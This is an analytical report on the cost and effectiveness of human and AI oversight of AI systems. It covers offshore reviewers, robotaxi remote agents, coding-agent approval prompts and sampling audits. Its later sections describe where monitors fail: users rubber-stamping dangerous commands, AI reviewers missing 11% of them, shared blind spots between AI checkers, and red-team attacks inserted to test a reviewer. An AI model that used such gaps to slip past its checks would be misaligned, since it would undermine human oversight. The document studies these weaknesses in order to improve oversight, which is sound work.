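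Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, note that some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles, and they warn that the gap between what is commercially desirable and what is appropriate is widening. The warning applies most strongly to a company that presents such a ratio as continuous monitoring, which Waymo does not do.

### How much of an AI's output needs checking

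A tool that reads documents can also report its confidence in each answer, to show where human help is needed. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much human review this saves. He tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork tasks, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling balances. Each model did the work in three ways, and he repeated each run three times, which produced 5,093 answers to score.

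Ahuja then calculated how much a firm would have to review to leave no more than 1% of all answers wrong. The reviewer starts with the tool's lowest-confidence answers and works up to a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, just as a firm would have to apply an existing cut-off to new work.

| How the tool worked | Accuracy | Share to review | Times the 1% limit held | Seconds per run |
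|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 |
| Also cited sources and stated confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 |
| Also rechecked its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 |

The 100% comes more from the method than from the tool's performance. Without a confidence signal, the reviewer can't choose what to skip, so Ahuja assumes the firm checks everything. But the plain tool got only 3.8% of answers wrong. A firm that checked a random 74% of the answers and fixed every mistake it found would also leave about 1% wrong on average. The confidence signal still saves a lot of work, but less than the fall from 100% to 49% suggests.

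Even so, a saving of this size can offset much of the wage gap. If both groups check everything, American reviewers at $39 an hour cost about three times as much as Kenyan reviewers at Sama's $12.50. If the Americans check only 49%, they cost about 50% more.

Ahuja didn't test any human reviewers, and his calculation assumes that they correct every error in the answers they check. If 5.2% of answers are wrong and 1% get through unreviewed, reviewers see the other 4.2%. If they caught only 80% of those, another 0.8% would get through, nearly doubling the errors that remain. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

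The answer key can be wrong too. In one of Ahuja's cases, the key misclassified a client, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. His automated checks missed the error, and he found it only because the result looked implausible.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and found that accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. Two systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. A buyer who chose the slightly more accurate system would therefore pay for about a third more human review.

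### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Reviewers can also make results worse by overruling an AI that was right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored differently. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

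The result depended mainly on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI beat people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment that they describe found both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
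| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human overseer would. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, adding an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI may lower average accuracy. But average accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, so a reviewer who slightly lowers it could still be worth having if they stop a rare fatal mistake.

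These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect, but newer evidence supports the original result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. They checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

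### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Wrong suggestions from an AI can make experts much less accurate. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they believed was an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

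Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test on a task close to ordinary annotation. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

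Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Their accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. But if the AI is usually right, a workflow that makes rejection tiresome can keep accuracy high while weakening oversight. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so a firm could improve its checking by choosing sceptical reviewers.

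*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported more encouraging results for people who checked whether court filings met legal requirements. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose overall. They accepted some of its wrong advice but caught most of its mistakes. The AI alone was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, but people with its help were more accurate than the AI alone on most of them.

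We can't learn much about rare errors from these experiments. Four of the last seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues showed each worker were wrong, whereas a reviewer of a good AI system might see one error in hundreds of items. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Similarly, in a recruitment experiment mentioned in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and did worse, than those with a deliberately imperfect one. Reviewers of a mature system could therefore catch well under 82% of even the easy errors.

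### What higher pay buys

The clearest evidence that pay can improve checking comes from proofreading. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, hid 20 typos in an article and paid online workers $0.50 to find them. Some workers received an extra $1 however well they did, and others received it only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos than workers who weren't offered the extra dollar, so tripling pay raised the share found by six to seven percentage points.

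The fear of not being paid had a similar effect. Workers who knew that finding a single typo would guarantee their $0.50 found 1.5 fewer typos than workers who had no such guarantee and might have expected the employer to reject poor work. This supports the earlier argument that the threat of losing a job, which is cheap for the employer but puts the risk on the worker, can make reviewers careful even without a bonus.

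Ho and colleagues tested four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer did better work. Reading an article twice will turn up more typos, but higher pay won't help a moderator understand a post in a dialect they don't know.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a large bonus helps with a task central to AI oversight. Online workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model, using only sentences about which an AI checker was unsure. Workers who got at least 80% right had their hourly pay doubled. The offer slowed them down but barely changed their overall accuracy. On the sentences the AI checker had got wrong, where human oversight matters most, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

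Paying for volume can lower the quality of work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) had people draw boxes around objects in photographs and scored how closely the boxes matched the correct ones. Linking pay to the amount of work in each image made people take longer and draw less accurate boxes.

| Task | Change in pay | Quantity or speed | Accuracy |
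|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | $1.50 instead of $0.50 | Same article for everyone | 1.3 more of 20 typos |
| Proofreading | $1 bonus for good work | Same article for everyone | 1.3 more of 20 typos |
| Checking emissions figures | £0.75 for the best 10%, added to £1.95 | Same ten tables for everyone | No meaningful change |
| Checking facts | Pay doubled for 80% accuracy | Slower | 67.3% to 68.9%, not significant |
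| Drawing boxes | Pay varied with workload | 227 seconds a task instead of 183 | Score fell from 73.7 to 69.1 |
| Drawing boxes | Workload bonus afterwards | 243 seconds a task instead of 183 | Score fell from 73.7 to 59.5 |

Most of these tests fixed the amount of work, so they don't show whether people would do more for higher pay. Ho and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which higher pay led people to do more work, but not more accurately. The bonus for checking emissions figures was also a weak test of pay, because a worker with a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75 could expect 7.5 pence on average, about 4% of the basic pay.

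The experiments last an hour or two, so they also leave out how a permanent pay rise affects who applies for a job and how long people stay. These effects may be the main benefit of higher wages. If better-paid moderators stay for three years instead of one, their employer keeps more people who know the rules well. The small effects of a bonus therefore don't prove that wages matter little.

### Practice, evidence and time

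In the Google DeepMind experiments, practice and better information were associated with larger gains in accuracy than the bonus was. Workers who saw search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, versus 67.3% for workers without help. In a later round, after some of the workers had gained experience with this or similar tasks, unaided workers were right 74.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues didn't assign practice at random, so something else may explain part of that rise.

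By then, the evidence no longer helped the practised workers, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. An employer therefore needs to keep revisiting the design of the reviewing screen, because information that helps beginners may mislead the same people a few months later.

Showing people correct answers can also improve their work. In the experiment with photographs, people who could see the right boxes for some objects scored 75.5, compared with 73.7 without them. An employer who already has those answers can show them at almost no cost.

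Time also matters, although the evidence is less clear. In the emissions study, the typical worker took 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, close to the 50-second limit that one of GIZ's experts described for moderators. Total time alone was barely correlated with accuracy, but workers who took longer did better once Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences between workers. They also cite an experiment in which people with less time to decide stayed closer to the AI's suggestion.

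Short experiments are a poor way to measure fatigue. Bogg and Birrell's participants watched cars for an hour in total, while Sama's labellers worked nine-hour shifts. The best evidence here is from Chandler and Kapelner (2012). *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* reports an experiment in which people were paid to mark tumour cells in medical images. Each image took about five minutes, and after ten images accuracy was 14 percentage points lower. But pay had fallen from ten cents for the first image to two cents by the ninth, and the people who carried on may have been the ones who rushed. Boredom, low pay and carelessness could each explain the drop.

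### Are offshore reviewers worse?

Chandler and Kapelner's experiment is also the closest to a direct comparison of onshore and offshore reviewers. They hired 1,318 people in the United States and 1,153 in India for the same task at the same piece rates. The US workers marked 66.8% of the cells to within two pixels of the centre, and the Indian workers 62.1%. The gap was 5.3 percentage points after adjustment for the experimental conditions. With a limit of five pixels, the scores were 92.4% and 88.1%.

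Workers who learned beforehand that the researchers would throw their labels away were 7.2 points less accurate. This drop was larger than the gap between Indian and American workers, and it was about the same for both groups. Some of the African annotators GIZ consulted didn't know the purpose of their tasks. In the experiment, workers who didn't know the purpose were not clearly less accurate than those who knew they were helping cancer research.

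This is weak evidence about Waymo's agents or TikTok's moderators. The workers were anonymous, the study is 14 years old, and nobody was checking an AI. People also chose whether to take part, and 85% of the Americans completed at least one image, compared with 67% of the Indians. Paying everyone the same piece rate helps isolate the effect of location, but a firm that offshores work pays local wages and can select and train its staff.

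No published experiment seems to have given trained onshore and offshore reviewers the same AI output and counted the errors each group catches. Waymo could easily run one, since its agents in Michigan and the Philippines answer the same kinds of request. Without such a test, neither the companies nor their critics have good grounds for claiming that location makes no difference or a large one.

### The cost of catching an error

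The hourly price of a reviewer is a poor measure of what oversight costs. Suppose 1% of an AI system's decisions are wrong and a person checks every decision at 17 cents each, the earlier estimate for a Kenyan moderator. At the detection rates in the emissions study, and with the same wage and pace, catching one swapped digit costs about $21, while catching one error that takes knowledge of the rules to spot costs about $55.

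Training that doubled the detection rate for the harder errors from 31% to 62% would halve the cost of catching each one, not counting the cost of the training. A client could then pay reviewers twice as much per hour and spend no more per error caught.

The number of reviewers can also be a misleading measure of oversight. If each reviewer sees 1,000 errors a year, 500 reviewers who catch 82% of them find 410,000, while 1,000 reviewers who catch 31% find 310,000. A law or union agreement that saved all 1,000 jobs would keep twice as many reviewers, but together they would catch about a quarter fewer errors.

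## Projections: human review as AI systems multiply

As companies deploy more AI systems, they will need more people to check them unless each system needs less checking.

### The growth condition

The number of people a company needs is

staff = *N* × *a* × *r* × *t* / *h*

where *N* is the number of AI systems, *a* the actions each one takes in a year, *r* the escalation rate, *t* the hours each review takes, and *h* the hours a year that one worker actually spends reviewing.

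If *h* doesn't change, headcount stays flat only if *r* × *t* falls as fast as *N* × *a* grows. If activity grows tenfold and the escalation rate drops to a fifth of its current level, the company needs twice the staff. To avoid hiring anyone, it would also have to halve the time per review, which is risky because the cases that still reach people tend to be harder.

Wages don't appear in this formula, but they determine what the staff cost. Whether that cost is a problem depends on what the extra activity earns. A robotaxi company collects a fare for every ride, so it can hire staff in proportion to its rides and spend the same share of each fare on oversight. A company that sells a flat monthly subscription earns nothing more when its customers' AI agents take ten times as many actions.

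### Robotaxis

Waymo had one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. Its fleet had reached about 4,000 cars by October, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which looks ambitious because Waymo's November recall filings covered only 4,488 cars.

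| Date | Cars | Agents on duty at the February ratio | Cut in agent time per car that would keep 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3,000 | 70 | None |
| October 2026 | 4,000 | 93 | 25% |
| End of 2026 (goal) | 8,000 | 187 | 63% |
| End of 2027 (goal) | 20,000 | 467 | 85% |

Filling 467 posts around the clock takes about 2,000 people. Under the middle wage assumptions used earlier, the cost of moving the offshore half to the United States would grow from $8 million a year to $54 million. That cost would still be about 2.3% of revenue if rides and fare revenue grew in proportion to the fleet.

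Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, offers a rough test of the growth condition. Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026) reports that the company went from one remote safety worker for every 20 cars to one for every 30. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis on September 30, 2025, according to EVMagz, and 2,768 a year later, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). If the two ratios applied on those two dates, the remote staff nearly doubled, from 48 to 92, because the fleet almost tripled while each worker covered only 50% more cars.

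Pony.ai could probably afford them, because its revenue from passenger fares grew almost fivefold over the same year. Wang (2026), in *从无人驾驶到无人运营，Robotaxi开始重算商业账*, notes that the operating cost per car falls only if spending on staff and depots grows more slowly than the fleet. Wang also reports that Pony.ai's newest cars broke even in Shenzhen at 23 rides a day. If one person is always on duty for every 30 cars, each ride uses 2.1 minutes of staff time, close to Waymo's 1.8. The two companies may therefore buy similar amounts of remote help per ride despite paying very different wages, although the match could be a coincidence.

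### Software agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on a user's instructions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, finds that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of such agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The person who checks a coding agent's work is usually its user, so the vendor pays nothing for that oversight, whatever the level of offshore wages.

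Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' checking changes with experience:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (new users) | Over 40% (after 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (after about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

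Experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. A fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session reduces the total only if the number of sessions grows by less than 64%. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so total interventions probably rose. This didn't create a shortage of reviewers, because each new user reviewed their own sessions. A shortage is more likely when one person runs dozens of agents.

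Human involvement is also less common for complex actions. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the simplest actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% of the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If each check took the same time, a company that switched from checking every action to checking only the irreversible ones could handle 125 times as many actions before it needed more reviewers. However, Claude made these classifications, so a company relying on them would need to know how often Claude mistakes an irreversible action for a reversible one.

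Asking people to approve every action doesn't work well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task during which a dangerous command replaced a routine one in an approval prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the AI reviewer the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

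Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since agents that don't stop to ask for approval are a better product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But the gap is very large, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the AI reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

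In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 59% of respondents wanted limits on what an agent can do, a view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.

A vendor could hire people in Manila to approve the commands instead. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, one user needs 25 minutes of review a day. Over 20 working days, that costs $104 at $12.50 an hour and $325 at $39. A $20 subscription can't cover either amount, though a company that already pays a developer's salary might accept the lower cost. Judging the commands is a harder problem than paying for the review, because a stranger can't easily tell whether deleting a folder is a serious mistake or what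 the user wanted.

### When volume outruns the reviewers

Naito argues that human review breaks down when AI lets outsiders submit work faster than an institution can add reviewers. In one example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), even though each decision is more reliable.

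A tripling is plausible. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. But that was a single month, and the tripling example also depends on the extra applications being as likely to be harmful as the old ones.

The example also counts only harms. An agency that approves medicines might also approve three times as many good ones, and the average approved medicine would be safer than before. Naito replies that where errors are severe, the number of serious failures matters, not the rate. That is persuasive for a disaster that could hurt millions of people at once, but less so for medicines, where patients also suffer if a good drug never reaches them.

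Naito limits the argument to cases that meet four conditions: errors do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish what is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone can submit. Robotaxis don't meet the last condition, because the company decides how many cars to run. Much of a coding agent's work doesn't meet the second, because a computer can run tests on it. Content moderation meets the last condition, because anyone can post, but not the first, because most individual posts do little harm.

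Naito also proves a more general result. If review work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed number of hours, the work must eventually exceed the capacity. Extra reviewers only delay this. If capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying it by *κ* buys

ln *κ* / ln(1 + *g*) years,

where *g* is the annual growth of the work. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years.

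A fixed budget pays for 3.1 times as many hours at $12.50 as at $39. By the same formula, this delays overload by 4.3 years if work grows by 30% a year, and by about 20 months if it doubles every year. A rule requiring onshore review would remove that delay. In Naito's terms, offshoring raises the level of capacity, but only slower growth in the work makes a lasting difference. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much each person can submit. A company could similarly cap how many actions its agents take.

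The most important assumption is that capacity can't grow by a percentage too. That is realistic for a patent office, which has to train its examiners and get its budget approved, but much less so for a contractor like TaskUs, which can recruit more people whenever a client orders more hours. Naito also proves that overload never comes if capacity grows as fast as the work. Capacity can grow that fast only if someone will pay for the extra hours and there are enough people to work them.

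### Are there enough workers?

The Philippine outsourcing industry employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and contributed 7.4% of national income, according to an outsourcing company's figures cited in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (Ferrer, 2026). The next table lists invented volumes of AI activity and the number of reviewers each would require, if a check takes 50 seconds and a worker spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing.

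| AI actions per day | People check everything | People check 10% | People check 1% | People check 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 | 3,400 |
| 10 billion | 34 million | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 |
| 100 billion | 340 million | 34 million | 3.4 million | 340,000 |

Checking every action would take more than twice as many workers as the whole Philippine industry employs at a billion actions a day, and no plausible wage would make it workable at 100 billion a day. Checking 1% of a billion daily actions would take about 2% of the industry's workers. The share of actions escalated to human reviewers matters far more than the size of any country's workforce.

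Robotaxis are unlikely to strain the supply of offshore workers. About 8,000 were in commercial service worldwide at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). At Waymo's February ratio of remote workers to vehicles, a million robotaxis would need around 98,000 remote workers, equal to about 6% of the Philippine outsourcing workforce.

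AI may also increase the supply of reviewers by automating other jobs. Ferrer cites an estimate, credited to the International Labour Organization, that 89% of Philippine outsourcing jobs face a high risk of automation. If even a small share of those jobs were automated, many call-centre workers would look for other work, and competition from them would hold down reviewers' wages.

If the jobs survive instead, offshore wages could rise, but the gap with American wages would close slowly. If an hour of offshore labour costs $12.50 and rises by 8% a year, while an American hour costs $39 and rises by 4%, the two would take about 30 years to meet. Companies that expand their use of AI quickly will feel the growth in the volume of review long before the wage gap closes.

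Far fewer reviewers are available for checks that need rare expertise. A trained worker anywhere can judge whether a car has room to pass a parked lorry, but few people can judge whether a contract is valid under Californian law or whether a change to a hospital's software is safe. Those who can may command high pay wherever they live. Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to become even scarcer.

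As AI takes over the easy checks, expert fees make up a larger share of the cost of review, and offshoring saves less. Suppose 95% of escalated cases go to an ordinary reviewer at 17 cents each, and the other 5% go to a lawyer who charges $400 an hour and spends six minutes on each. The average check costs $2.16, and the lawyer accounts for more than 90% of it. Tripling the cost of the ordinary reviewers would raise the total by only 15%.

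### Checking samples instead of everything

A company can have an AI reviewer check every action and use people only for doubtful cases, appeals and random samples. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a version of this for software, in which each kind of problem goes to the simplest mechanism that can detect it, and each layer passes on the evidence the next one needs.

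The savings are large. Suppose an AI check costs one cent, the AI reviewer sends 1% of actions to people, and people also check a random sample of 3,000. For a million actions, the cost is:

| Who checks | At Sama's $12.50 an hour | At $39 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| People check everything | $170,000 | $540,000 |
| An AI reviewer checks everything, people check 1% and the sample | $12,210 | $17,020 |

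Using American reviewers instead of Kenyan ones adds $370,000 to the cost when people check everything, but less than $5,000 in the layered system. A company that can't afford American wages for full review could still afford them in the layered system.

Catalini and colleagues warn that AI models may share blind spots, which would make them less effective at checking each other. If 1% of a million actions are wrong, an AI reviewer that catches 89% of the errors misses 1,100. A second AI reviewer that is just as good and makes unrelated mistakes would reduce that to about 120. But if half of the first reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that both models share, about 610 errors get through. The two cases can look similar in the company's own records, because nothing marks a bad action as an error when both reviewers approve it.

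People can share blind spots with AI too. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have blocked about 16. Adding the testers' decisions to the AI check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who audits a sample should do better, especially if they have plenty of time and don't see the AI's verdict first.

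A reviewer who recognises every error needs a sample of about 3/*p* items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, where *p* is the error rate. For an error rate of one in 1,000, that is about 3,000 items, which would cost $510 to review at the Kenyan price. The sample has to be about 3,650 items if the reviewer recognises only 82% of errors, and about 9,700 if the reviewer recognises 31%, the rate for the harder errors in the emissions experiment.

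The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of actions, because three thousand random items are as informative about a billion actions as about a million. The growth condition therefore doesn't apply to this part of human oversight. Sampling also partly answers Naito's objection that when an AI checks an AI, someone must still verify the checker, since people can do that with a sample of fixed size. But a sample only measures how often the checker fails, and the company still has to act on the result. Knowing the average failure rate is also not enough where a single missed error could be fatal.

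A company also needs a separate sample for each group it cares about. Meta's AI reviewers could look accurate overall while failing in Amharic, and covering 50 languages would take 150,000 items. Random samples also contain few errors. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Including more suspicious items, and correcting for that in the totals, gives a better estimate for the same amount of work.

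Sampling is nearly useless for catching very rare disasters. A sample of 3,000 has about a 0.3% chance of including an error that happens once in a million actions. Finding one reliably would take about three million checks, costing roughly $510,000 in Kenya or $1.6 million in the United States. Provoking such failures on purpose is cheaper. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of Claude Code's work. After Anthropic strengthened its AI reviewer, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. This testing takes a few highly skilled people, so moving it to a low-wage country would save very little.
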